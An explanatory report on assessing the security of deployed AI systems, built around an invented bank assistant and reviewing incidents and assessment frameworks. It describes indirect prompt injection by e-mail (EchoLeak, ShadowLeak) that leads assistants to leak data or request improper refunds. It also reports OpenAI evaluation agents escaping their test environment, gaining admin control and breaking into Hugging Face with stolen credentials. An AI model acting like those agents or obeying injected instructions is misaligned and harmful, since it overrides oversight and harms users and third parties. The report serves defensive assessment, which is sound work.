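The bank can't reliably stop malicious e-mails from taking over its assistant, but it can restrict what a hijacked assistant can do. Under least privilege, the assistant can look up accounts, search policy documents and issue small refunds, but it can't change a customer's address, open the loan scorer's files or raise its own refund limit.

The daily refund cap limits the bank's loss to £2,000 a day even if every malicious e-mail works, but the total grows until somebody notices. If the attack starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday morning, the attacker can use up four days' allowance, or £8,000. The cap does not prevent the prompt injection itself, and the assistant may also give customers false information.

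Separate credentials limit how much information an attacker can steal. For each conversation, a bank can give its AI assistant a temporary pass that opens only the logged-in customer's records. An attacker who hijacks that conversation can then reach only those records. Many companies would find it simpler to give the assistant one account that opens every customer's records, but if a bank with 200,000 customers did this, a hijacked assistant could read all of their records. E-mail is harder to secure because a sender can forge an address, so the bank shouldn't issue a pass until the customer has followed a link and logged in.

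Each tool should also have its own credentials, so that a stolen key to the document store can't be used to issue refunds. The assistant should never use an employee's login, or its refunds will appear in the logs under the employee's name.

The bank can require human approval for costly actions. If staff have to approve every refund above £20, and there are 300 of these a day at two minutes each, reviews will take ten hours of staff time a day. Tired staff tend to approve requests without checking them properly. Reviewers also need to see the payment records, because a hijacked assistant can write a convincing summary of a false claim. Attackers who learn the threshold will request refunds that don't exceed it, so the daily limit is still necessary.

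Companies have no agreed standard for setting such permissions. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts which areas of AI security most needed work. The respondents ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, one place above confidential computing. The ranking reflects opinion, and some of the authors disclose a commercial interest in it. One co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents.

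### RAND's five security levels

The protection a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers a system should withstand. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
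| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Few people with access, two-person approval, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, attempts to smuggle weights out |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation, except for specially protected hardware that serves users |

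From SL3 upwards, RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

RAND's security levels give companies and governments a common vocabulary, but they rest on expert judgement. RAND did not compare thefts at companies with and without the controls. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its lists of controls are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

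An assessor also shouldn't treat the levels as a percentage of controls met. A company with 95% of the SL3 controls may have a forgotten copy of the weights on an old server, and encryption elsewhere won't protect that copy. The levels cover prompt injection and poisoned training data only where these help someone steal the weights, so a host could reach SL4 even if its model follows instructions in malicious e-mails.

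In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable. Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a standard meant to let leading developers reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, model weights stay in isolated enclaves, each in a single building, with hardware that limits what can leave.

The draft adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which many organisations already use. It requires companies to test whether data can escape, but it lets them choose how often to test and how much outgoing traffic to allow. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one allowed a hundred times as much outgoing traffic as the other, so a customer would need to know each company's limit.

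RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods developers use to build better models. It identifies 44 ways to steal these methods and proposes five more levels. Limiting outgoing traffic gives the methods little protection, since an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### What developers promise and what outsiders can confirm

By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had published policies in which they promised stronger protection for riskier models. RAND noted that these policies often specified which attackers a model should withstand but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. Since then, OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief have contributed to the SL5 draft. Their involvement shows that the companies take the threat seriously. However, the draft describes protections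 to build, and doesn't record which ones any company has installed. Thiergart and colleagues also caution that the listed contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

Outsiders do examine some of these controls. The security firm Irregular, for example, sells audits and security assessments to leading developers. But a private audit is of little use to the bank if it can't read the findings. *AI Security Priorities* also lists protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important things still to develop, so two auditors may not check the same things. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular and would profit from more auditing, but the lack of an agreed method is a real obstacle for anyone who wants to compare hosts.

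Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as where they store the weights and how their alarms work, but they could safely publish more than a general promise. For example, a host could state how many people can copy its most capable model, what share of the weights could leave in a year, and when an outside team last tried to smuggle out a file. Customers could compare those figures between hosts, and an auditor could confirm them without publishing anything else.

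### Reading, reviewing and trying

An assessor can check most access controls by comparing the configuration with the logs. The configuration for the loan scorer's file, for example, allows four employees to open it. The logs for the past 90 days show that two of them never did, so they may not need access. The logs also show that a backup program copies the file every night, so anyone who controls that program has access too.

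Finally, she tries to get past the control. She logs in as an ordinary employee and tries to open the file, then searches the network for other copies. She also sends a harmless file of the same size to an outside address, to see whether anything blocks it and how long the security team takes to call. At SL4, RAND recommends running such attempts automatically and continuously, and having a team look for more creative routes.

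A reviewer who checked only the configuration would have concluded that four people had access, and would have missed a copy that nobody had opened in that period if they had relied only on the logs.

| Control | How to try to get past it | Number to record |
|---|---|---|
| Few people with access | Open the file from an ordinary account; search for stray copies | People and programs able to copy the weights |
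| Two-person approval | Submit a change and try to approve it alone | Changes that went through without a second person |
| Encryption | Try to open every known copy without the key | Share of copies that the tester could read |
| Limit on outgoing traffic | Send out a harmless file as large as the model | Days to move a tenth of the weights; minutes until someone responds |
| Limits on queries | Send 10,000 queries from 100 test accounts | Queries answered before the system blocks them |
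| Least privilege and separate credentials | Use the assistant's credentials directly | Customer records within reach; largest loss per day |
| Human approval | Add false refund requests to the queue | Share that staff approve |

The number of people with access, the number of records within reach and the largest daily loss are particularly useful to a governance framework because they don't depend on how cleverly an attacker words a request, and two competent assessors should get nearly the same answer. The count of people can still be too low, because a search may miss a copy. The results for query limits and human approval depend more on the tester, so a report should describe what the tester tried. Confidential computing is harder to express as a number. An assessor can confirm that the protected area rejects unapproved code, but this does little to show whether the approved code can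 leak the weights.

The *AI Verify Testing Framework* already includes questions about most of these controls, including limits on what the AI can access, but it doesn't require numbers. The bank can answer "yes" to check 5.7, which covers the deployment environment, whether 4 or 400 people can copy the loan scorer. IMDA could add a box for the number without requiring any new software, and an assessor could verify most of the figures for the bank's own systems in a few days.

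The bank would have to enter "unknown" for how many people can copy the hosted model's weights and for the host's limit on outgoing traffic, unless the host supplied the figures. The bank can fill in the rows for the assistant's credentials and refunds because it sets those limits itself.

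## What incidents and surveys show about deployed systems

The bank's unanswered questions about its host matter because several recent intruders reached companies through their AI suppliers. Incidents show which weaknesses attackers exploit outside research and commissioned tests. But companies notice only some attacks and disclose even fewer, so incidents are poor evidence of how common each kind of attack is. The six cases below date from 2025 and 2026 and began in different ways.

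### Exposed and stolen keys

In 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published an API key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An API key is a password that one program uses to identify itself to another. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), this one gave access to at least 60 private models, some of them apparently fine-tuned on data from SpaceX or Tesla. GitGuardian, a firm that scans public code for exposed secrets, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The article reports no misuse, but anyone who found the key could have queried the models for two months.

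A scan of public code caught this leak, but the first warning reached only the employee. With a company's permission, an assessor could test its response by publishing a worthless key in its name and timing how long the security team takes to react.

The most damaging theft of keys among the six cases began at Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials to read secrets that customers had stored with it, such as API keys. On 24 October, an intruder reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's later admission that, for a limited set of accounts, the first breach also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Of the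 six cases, this comes closest to a theft of model weights. "Incomplete" could mean that the models were only partly trained or that the intruder got only part of each.

Three of Fireworks' customers have traced incidents of their own to the company. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, sets out their accounts side by side:

- Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. On 7 October, an intruder with Fireworks' valid credentials read drivers' licence data there. Uber's alerts never went off, and it learned of the theft from its supplier two days later.
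- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of customers' chats with its AI.
- Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a folder of recorded programming sessions. Some of the recordings contained passwords that nobody had removed.

None of the public statements confirms that a single intrusion lay behind all three.

The damage spread furthest at Cursor. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* reports that the attacker used the passwords to enter some of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker then used another stolen credential to place a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in Cursor's extension marketplace. The copy stayed there for about 11 hours on 29 October and tried to give the attacker permanent access to each user's computer.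 At most 5,000 people received it.

An access audit might have caught these problems, but testing the models would not have. An assessor would list what each key held by a supplier gives access to, then use the key from an unfamiliar network to see whether anyone notices. At Uber, this test could have revealed that the alerts did not work. At Cursor, searching the shared folder for passwords would have found the ones the attacker used. The bank should ask the same questions about the company that hosts its assistant's model, particularly how many customer conversations the host keeps and for how long.

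### What thieves do with stolen access

Fireworks has linked its October breach to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a practice known as LLMjacking. The victim is billed for the buyers' use of the models. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that at least 14 platforms for building or hosting AI applications disclosed security incidents in October and early November, according to the cloud security firm Wiz. Many of the attackers targeted the settings where the platforms store customers' keys. Wiz found no flaw common to all 14 platforms and too little evidence to attribute the attacks to one group.

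Wiz also tracked stolen keys from two companies. In both cases, someone tested the key with a single query within 30 minutes of the theft. The first key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The second received about 1.7 million in 13 hours. Together, the two keys ran up more than $100,000 of usage at list prices. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites larger losses from Google's incident responders, in which charges passed $100,000 in a single day or reached $1 million before the victim cut off access.

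This kind of attack is easy to detect once the heavy use begins. If the bank's assistant normally makes 20,000 calls a day, 800,000 calls in 30 hours is 32 times its usual rate. A spending limit would cap the loss, and a tester could check the limit by exceeding it. But the few dozen test calls in the first days would not stand out from normal traffic, so the bank also needs to restrict which computers can use the key.

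### A malicious file on a model-sharing site

Some attackers trick developers into installing malicious software themselves. In May 2026, *Fake OpenAI privacy filter Hugging Face attack* (2026) described a download on Hugging Face, discovered by the security firm HiddenLayer, that imitated a small tool published by OpenAI. It included a loading program that fetched software for stealing information from Windows computers. The account is an unsigned blog post, so the details deserve some caution, but criminals have long used this method with ordinary software, publishing malicious packages under names that resemble popular ones.

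The attack didn't depend on anything a model had learned. A developer who checked the publisher's identity, or opened the file on an isolated machine, would have avoided most of the harm. AI Verify's supply chain check includes roughly these precautions. An assessor could test whether staff follow them by watching a few developers install a model.

### Instructions hidden in e-mail

EchoLeak is the case closest to the bank's fear about its assistant. In 2025, the firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's e-mails and documents, by sending one e-mail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into parts. The e-mail contained instructions, which Copilot followed when it retrieved the message. Copilot could read much more than that message, and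 it put what it found into a request that the attacker could observe. The user didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft repaired the service and reported no known attacks on customers.

Each part except the second is ordinary software design. Copilot needs to read e-mail and documents to be useful, but it didn't need a way to send their contents to an outside address. A tester acting in the model's place might have found that route.

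Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw in July 2024. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found in February 2024 that a malicious e-mail could make Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, whereas EchoLeak, the following year, needed no click. The 2024 fix had blocked one way of sending data out but had not stopped the model from following instructions in e-mails.

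A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and the stolen data left from there, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed the theft.

### Extraction through ordinary accounts

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six AI companies based in China of copying the abilities of American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) names the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a form of model extraction.

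The accusation comes from a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead, and outsiders can't easily check it. But it is technically plausible, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. The developers still have their models, but they may have lost part of their lead to competitors who didn't pay for the research.

A conventional penetration test would probably miss such a campaign, so the test of query limits suggested earlier is more relevant. Even with a good detector, it is hard to define what counts as an attack, because a large customer may also send millions of queries and differs from a competitor training a copy largely in what it does with the answers afterwards.

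### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. While trying to solve their test tasks, they found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to break into parts of the site between 11 and 13 July. They obtained production credentials, limited internal data and four private collections of code.

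Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that the company's monitoring system used a language model to pick out suspicious events from the server logs. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day.

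OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, its agents were already leaving each other messages in the package service, and some had reached the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cyber evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

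A vulnerability scanner wouldn't have recognised a flaw that nobody had reported. A red team trying to reach the internet from the test environment might have found it, and would at least have shown how much depended on one shared service. The alert of 27 June worked, so OpenAI most needed to know who could stop an evaluation and what evidence they would require. It could have learned this from a drill, which would have cost less than a red team.

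Outside researchers had found the same kinds of weakness at Hugging Face years earlier. TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk* reports that Lasso Security collected at least 1,500 exposed keys to the site, 655 of which let the holder change files. In TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), researchers describe breaking into Hugging Face and two other platforms by uploading malicious models. The platforms fixed those flaws. In 2026, the agents again used exposed keys and an uploaded file, so passing a re-test in 2024 would have been weak evidence of the site's resistance to attack two years later.

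### Counting the routes

| Case | How it began | Who found it | Known loss | Assessment most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI key, 2025 | Employee published a key | Outside researchers | None reported; 60 or more private models exposed | Scan for exposed keys, with a timed response |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Model obeyed an e-mail | Outside researchers | None known | Red-team exercise, or a tester in the model's place |
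| Fake OpenAI tool, 2026 | Developers ran a malicious download | Outside researchers | Information from users' computers | Supply-chain check |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents left their test environment and used exposed keys and software flaws | Hugging Face | Credentials, some internal data, private code | Containment test and response drill; penetration test of the site |
| Extraction campaigns, 2026 | Ordinary queries | Developers and US agencies | Part of the developers' lead | Query test from many accounts |
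| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Misused internal credentials | Fireworks | Keys, datasets, incomplete models, customers' data | Access audit |

Three of the six cases (xAI, the fake tool and Fireworks) began with an ordinary security weakness. Only EchoLeak began purely with a model's learned behaviour. The extraction campaigns needed no flaw in the usual sense, because the attackers used the service as any customer would.

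The Hugging Face breach belongs in both groups. For Hugging Face, it was an intrusion through exposed keys and software flaws, but for OpenAI the problem began with behavior its models had learned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

These numbers can't give a rate, because the cases were chosen for their differences. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that criminals used a text message to trick their way into Mixpanel, an analytics firm, and took data about OpenAI's customers. Adding that supplier breach would bring the number of ordinary cases to four, and adding ShadowLeak would bring the number that began with learned behaviour to two.

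Even a complete list of published incidents would be misleading, because

published incidents = actual incidents × share that victims notice and publish

and the share differs between attacks. Suppose that companies notice and publish half of all thefts of keys but only one in 20 successful prompt injections. If the public record then held 30 thefts and 10 injections, the true numbers would be 60 and 200. A stolen key produces a bill, whereas an improper refund may look like any other refund. Researchers push the numbers the other way when they publish flaws that no criminal has used, as Aim Security did with EchoLeak.

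### Gaps in the public records

A vulnerability record describes a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The main public catalogue, CVE, gives each flaw a number, and NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as a severity score. Microsoft scored EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while NIST's database gives it 7.5, or "high". Both classify it as an information-disclosure vulnerability. That label describes the harm and could also apply to a badly configured web server, so counting records by label doesn't show how many flaws came from a model's behaviour.

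The catalogue suits software with numbered versions, which users can fix by installing the next one. Customers can't update a hosted model themselves, and every other language model may share its tendency to follow instructions in e-mails. It is unclear whether this tendency should count as one flaw, one per model, or one per product that lets a model read e-mail. Without an agreed rule, two databases can hold very different totals for the same year.

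Public databases of AI attacks and accidents, such as the AI Incident Database, depend heavily on press reports and voluntary submissions, so they miss incidents that neither journalists nor companies report. The law fills some of this gap by requiring companies to disclose some thefts of personal data, as Uber did in notices to several US states. But a bank might have no duty to tell the public if its AI assistant paid 40 improper refunds without leaking personal data.

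Early reports can also be wrong, so incident databases need to revisit entries made in an incident's first week. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, and corrected this about a month after it discovered the breach. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that the first warning about the Notion leak, on 2 November, seemed to concern only synthetic test data. By 8 November, Notion had confirmed the loss of real conversations. The reported number of affected Uber drivers also grew. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* counted 7,870 from notices in three states, while Inc. Russia later put the total at nearly 150,000.

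Researchers often delay publishing a flaw until it is fixed, so that attackers can't use it first. OpenAI learned of the ShadowLeak flaw in June 2025, fixed it in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved. Such delays are sensible, but they leave the public record for any given month incomplete when that month ends.

Outside investigators could make the record more reliable if companies gave them enough access. After the Hugging Face breach, two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their task therefore excluded the missed warnings of May and June, which the public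 knows about mainly from OpenAI's own report. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The access it wants includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Decoy systems avoid the problem of disclosure because the researchers who run them see every attempt. In 2026 Symantec, a security firm, put a fake unprotected AI service on the internet. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most came from people or programs looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. One sender tried to use the decoy to direct an automated tool for breaking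 into other computers. The decoy shows that attackers look for unprotected models, but not how many companies leave one open.

### What surveys can add

A survey can reach companies that would never publicly disclose an incident, but the answers depend on its sponsor, sample and question wording.

Several widely quoted figures measure working practices rather than breaches. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2025 UpGuard survey in which over 80% of workers used AI tools their employer had not approved, 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform, and 52% had received no training in using AI safely. UpGuard sells products for managing cyber risk, so it benefits when employers worry about that risk. The first figure also depends on what counts as use, since it could include both people who tried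 a chatbot once and people who paste in customer files every day.

The same paper cites a 2025 SANS Institute survey in which 66% of security monitoring teams could not keep up with their alerts, and a 2024 ISC2 survey in which 67% of organisations reported security staff shortages. SANS sells security training and ISC2 certifies security professionals, so both could benefit from such findings, but the results are still believable. They matter for AI Verify's checks on monitoring because logs offer no protection if the security team has no time to read them.

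The results of surveys that ask directly about breaches depend on what respondents count as one. Suppose that 1% of companies suffered an attack on an AI system last year, and a survey asks companies whether they had "an AI-related security incident". If 5% of the others answer yes because an employee pasted a confidential document into a chatbot, the survey will report about 6%, most of it unrelated to attacks. Companies that did not notice an attack will answer no, which lowers the figure by an unknown amount.

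Figures on missing controls need a comparison group. If a survey finds that 90% of companies with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI, that is evidence that the controls help only if the share is lower among companies without a breach. Official statisticians are better placed to survey both groups because they have no product to sell and can draw a random sample. They could also ask when each company last tested its AI system's security and who ran the test, which would be harder to misunderstand than a question about whether the system is secure.

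### Where incidents and experiments differ

Indirect prompt injection works both in laboratory tests and against products with real customers. Competitors in the 2025 contest succeeded most often with instructions hidden in material that the agent read, and EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the earlier Copilot flaw all relied on the same method. Extraction through ordinary accounts also works in both settings.

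Researchers can break almost any defence against prompt injection, yet neither EchoLeak nor ShadowLeak, two prompt injection flaws, has a known victim. Stolen keys, however, have cost companies large sums. This is probably partly because a thief can sell access to a model within days, while a hijacked assistant is useful to an attacker only for what its owner lets it do. That could change as companies give their assistants more authority over payments.

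Experiments also tend to cover attacks within a single system, whereas the Fireworks intruders moved from a supplier to its customers and, in Cursor's case, to the customer's own users.

None of the six cases involves classifier evasion, training data poisoning or membership inference, though much of the research literature is about these attacks. Criminals may have little use for them while easier ones work, but victims would also struggle to notice them. If the fraud ring's backdoor worked, the bank would see a group of borrowers with good records who took out large loans and stopped paying. It would probably write the loans off as bad debts, and the attack would not be recorded in any incident database.

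## Putting the evidence into one security assessment

An assessor who has read the bank's documents, attacked its assistant and audited its accounts has many findings of different kinds. There is no settled way to turn them into a judgement that customers and regulators can use. In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues complain that standards for AI security have multiplied but that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance.

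The agenda gives several reasons. Attacks such as data poisoning and distillation don't fit existing audit procedures. Specialists haven't agreed on what to test, and many attacks have no reliable testing tool. Methods designed for today's systems may soon be out of date. Companies also tend to improve whatever an auditor measures, which may do little for their defences.

This diagnosis is informed opinion. A workshop of 14 people scored the topics, and individual specialists then wrote the sections. But the agenda cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report that found only 37% of organisations had a process for evaluating the security of AI tools before deploying them.

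Gekker and colleagues propose seven projects. Governments would run red-team exercises against leading developers, using intelligence about real attackers. In "purple-team" exercises, attackers and defenders would work together, so that defenders learn from each attack as it happens. Three more projects would write detailed audit procedures, automate some checks, and repeat checks continuously. Another would set rules on who may audit whom. The last would research three questions that are good to ask about existing methods too: whether assessments find real flaws, whether different assessors get the same results, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents.

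### Starting from the threats

One approach is to list the threats first and then choose tests to match them. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) adapts STRIDE, an established list of six kinds of threat to software, to AI systems. For example, "tampering" now includes poisoning the training data, and "elevation of privilege" includes prompting a model to bypass its restrictions.

The assessor starts with a description of the system and works through six phases: scope, inventory of assets, threat modelling, vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and report. Each threat gets a risk score,

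risk = likelihood × impact

with both factors on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical. The output is a list of threats in order of risk, with suggested repairs.

Only the people who proposed the method have reported trying it, on one chatbot in a sandbox. The chatbot read customers' e-mails, much like the bank's assistant. They ran 50 malicious prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the e-mails, after which 15% succeeded. The risk score fell from 20 to 10.

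The fall is weak evidence of security because the paper doesn't report any attacks adapted to the new defences. When Nasr and colleagues re-tested spotlighting, a similar defence, an adaptive search nearly always beat it. Some of the published figures may also be rounded, since each category had 30 runs and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 75%, 85% or 15%.

The score depends on the analyst. The paper gives no rule for converting a 15% success rate into a likelihood of 2, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that different assessors may score the same system differently.

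### Scoring controls by rule

Fixed rules can remove some of this judgement. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, use ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and their mitigations, kept by the American research organisation MITRE. An assessor inspects a project's files and scores each security control from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Software then combines the scores. For each mitigation in the catalogue, some controls are mandatory and others can substitute for one another:

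mitigation strength = min(weakest mandatory control, strongest substitute)

The software then rates each attack technique's feasibility, also from 0 to 3. If the optional safeguards are in good order, the rating is 3 minus the strength of the weakest core mitigation. Suppose a core mitigation for the bank's assistant requires least privilege, which scores 3, and either query limits, which score 1, or abuse detection, which scores 2. The higher-scoring alternative counts, so the mitigation's strength is min(3, 2) = 2. If no other core mitigation is weaker, the attack's feasibility is 1. If the bank switched off abuse detection, feasibility would rise to 2. Anyone can trace the result back to the files it is based on.

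Huang and colleagues tried the framework on five public code repositories, using 15 of its 62 controls and 54 attack techniques. When they hypothetically set eight controls to the maximum score, a summary index of risk fell by 7% to 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the highest feasibility level. They also implemented two controls, a software inventory and an automated code scan, in copies of two projects. In each copy, one of the 54 techniques moved down a level.

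The evaluation didn't include attacks on any of the projects, so the results don't show whether a low rating means that attacks fail. The paper also reports 302 successful proofs about the scoring logic, for example that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible, but these don't establish that any system is secure.

The assessors were less consistent than the software. Two of them scored the same 15 controls on two projects and agreed exactly on 60% of the 30 scores. All but one of the disagreements were by a single level. They often differed when a document described a practice but no file showed that the project enforced it. The bank's refund tool had the same problem when its £50 limit existed only in the chat page. An assessor who read the design documents could have given that control full marks.

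### Published lists of tests

The World Digital Technology Academy's *Generative AI Application Security Testing and Validation Standard* (2024) sets out tests for assessors to run on applications built on language models, from the choice of model to monitoring in service. Each test has a requirement, a method and an expected result. For prompt injection, the tester sends a wide range of direct and indirect malicious inputs, and the expected result is that the model handles them safely every time. For agents, the standard calls for attempts to break the system, simulations, and checks that the agent can't exceed its permissions.

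Specialists from many large AI companies and universities helped to write or review the standard, which covers much more than AI Verify does. But its prompt injection test doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass mark, so one tester could send 40 e-mails and another 4,000, and both could report the same result. Some expected results are also unclear. One test requires an agent to ask for human approval before actions that raise security concerns, but the expected result is that it asks before any action. An agent that looked up an account without asking would meet the requirement but fail the test. The standard doesn't include any results from trials of its tests.

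SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is more exact but narrower. It is a testing company's plan for assessing products that filter a model's inputs and outputs. Testers install each product with its recommended settings and run 32 scenarios several times each. The product should stop something harmful in 24 of them and allow legitimate work, such as a training document about prompt injection, in the other eight. A product scores 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for only blocking it, 25% for only logging it and 0% for neither. The bank might consider 25% too high for a product that logged the attack but let the refund go through.

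It is a plan, so it contains no results. A high score would also apply to the filter, and the bank would still have to test its refund tool and permissions.

### Arguing for a claim

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system and links it to the evidence through a structured argument. Engineers have long used assurance cases to argue that railways and nuclear plants are safe. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a related framework. The assessor describes the system and its security requirements, decides which parts to evaluate, and gathers evidence from threat modelling, tests and audits. The output is a level of assurance, from basic to high, which the organisation keeps under review. The framework is conceptual, and Shukla and colleagues say it still needs validation.

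In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose a method for keeping such a judgement up to date. It links each claim to a risk, a control and evidence, and reduces the evidence to success or failure. If a control fails, so does the claim that depends on it. They compared thirteen existing frameworks against their own benchmark and found them too dependent on documents and occasional reviews. Their own framework reached the benchmark's "posture-ready" level, as would be expected because they designed both. They also worked through an example with Microsoft 365 Copilot. The method covers trustworthy AI in general, not just security.

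| Method | Inputs | Output | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | System description, analyst's judgement | Threats with risk scores, and repairs | By its authors, on one sandbox chatbot |
| Rules based on ATLAS | Project files, scored control by control | Feasibility of each attack technique | By its authors, on five code repositories, without attacks |
| Test standard for generative AI | The application and its settings | Comparison with each expected result | No results in the standard |
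| Test plan for filters | A filter in a test application | Percentage scores | No results in the plan |
| Security assurance framework | Requirements, threats, tests, audits | Level of assurance | None yet |
| TAIP | Claims, controls, current evidence | Success or failure for each claim | By its authors, on their own benchmark and one example |

There is no evidence that systems that do well under any of these methods suffer fewer attacks, so for now the bank has to choose between the methods on the strength of their reasoning. One advantage of an assurance case is that it can use the others: STRIDE-AI to find threats, the test standard as a checklist, and scores as one kind of evidence.

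### The refund claim, worked through

The bank and its results are invented, but the steps would be the same for a real system. The bank found in tests that malicious e-mails can hijack the assistant, so it changes the refund tool to pay only after the account holder has logged in and confirmed the refund. It can then make the limited claim that **an outsider who can send e-mail but can't log in cannot cause a refund that the account holder hasn't confirmed.**

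The claim follows if four statements are true. The assessor looks for three kinds of evidence for each.

| Statement | Documents | Tests | Access audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can move money only through the refund tool | Diagram of payment connections | Try the assistant's credentials on every other payment program | List of accounts that can order payments |
| The tool pays only with a valid confirmation | Code review | Send 400 requests with missing or false confirmations | List of people who can change the code |
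| Only a logged-in account holder can create a confirmation | Design of the login page | Try to create one with the assistant's credentials | List of programs that can issue confirmations |
| Each confirmation covers one amount and one card, and works once | Specification | Change the amount or card; use a confirmation twice | Comparison of payments with confirmations over 90 days |

The tester takes the model's place, and the refund tool rejects all 400 of her requests. The access audit then finds that an older refund program, which the call centre still uses, accepts the assistant's credentials and never requires a confirmation. The tester would not have found this by sending more requests to the new tool. The bank withdraws the assistant's permission to use the old program, and she confirms that the program now rejects the assistant's requests.

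Testers also send malicious e-mails in 30 scenarios, with up to 100 attempts in each. In 9 scenarios the assistant requests an improper refund, but according to the payment records, none was paid. These tests mainly check for attack routes that nobody thought to list. The security argument doesn't depend on the assistant resisting the e-mails.

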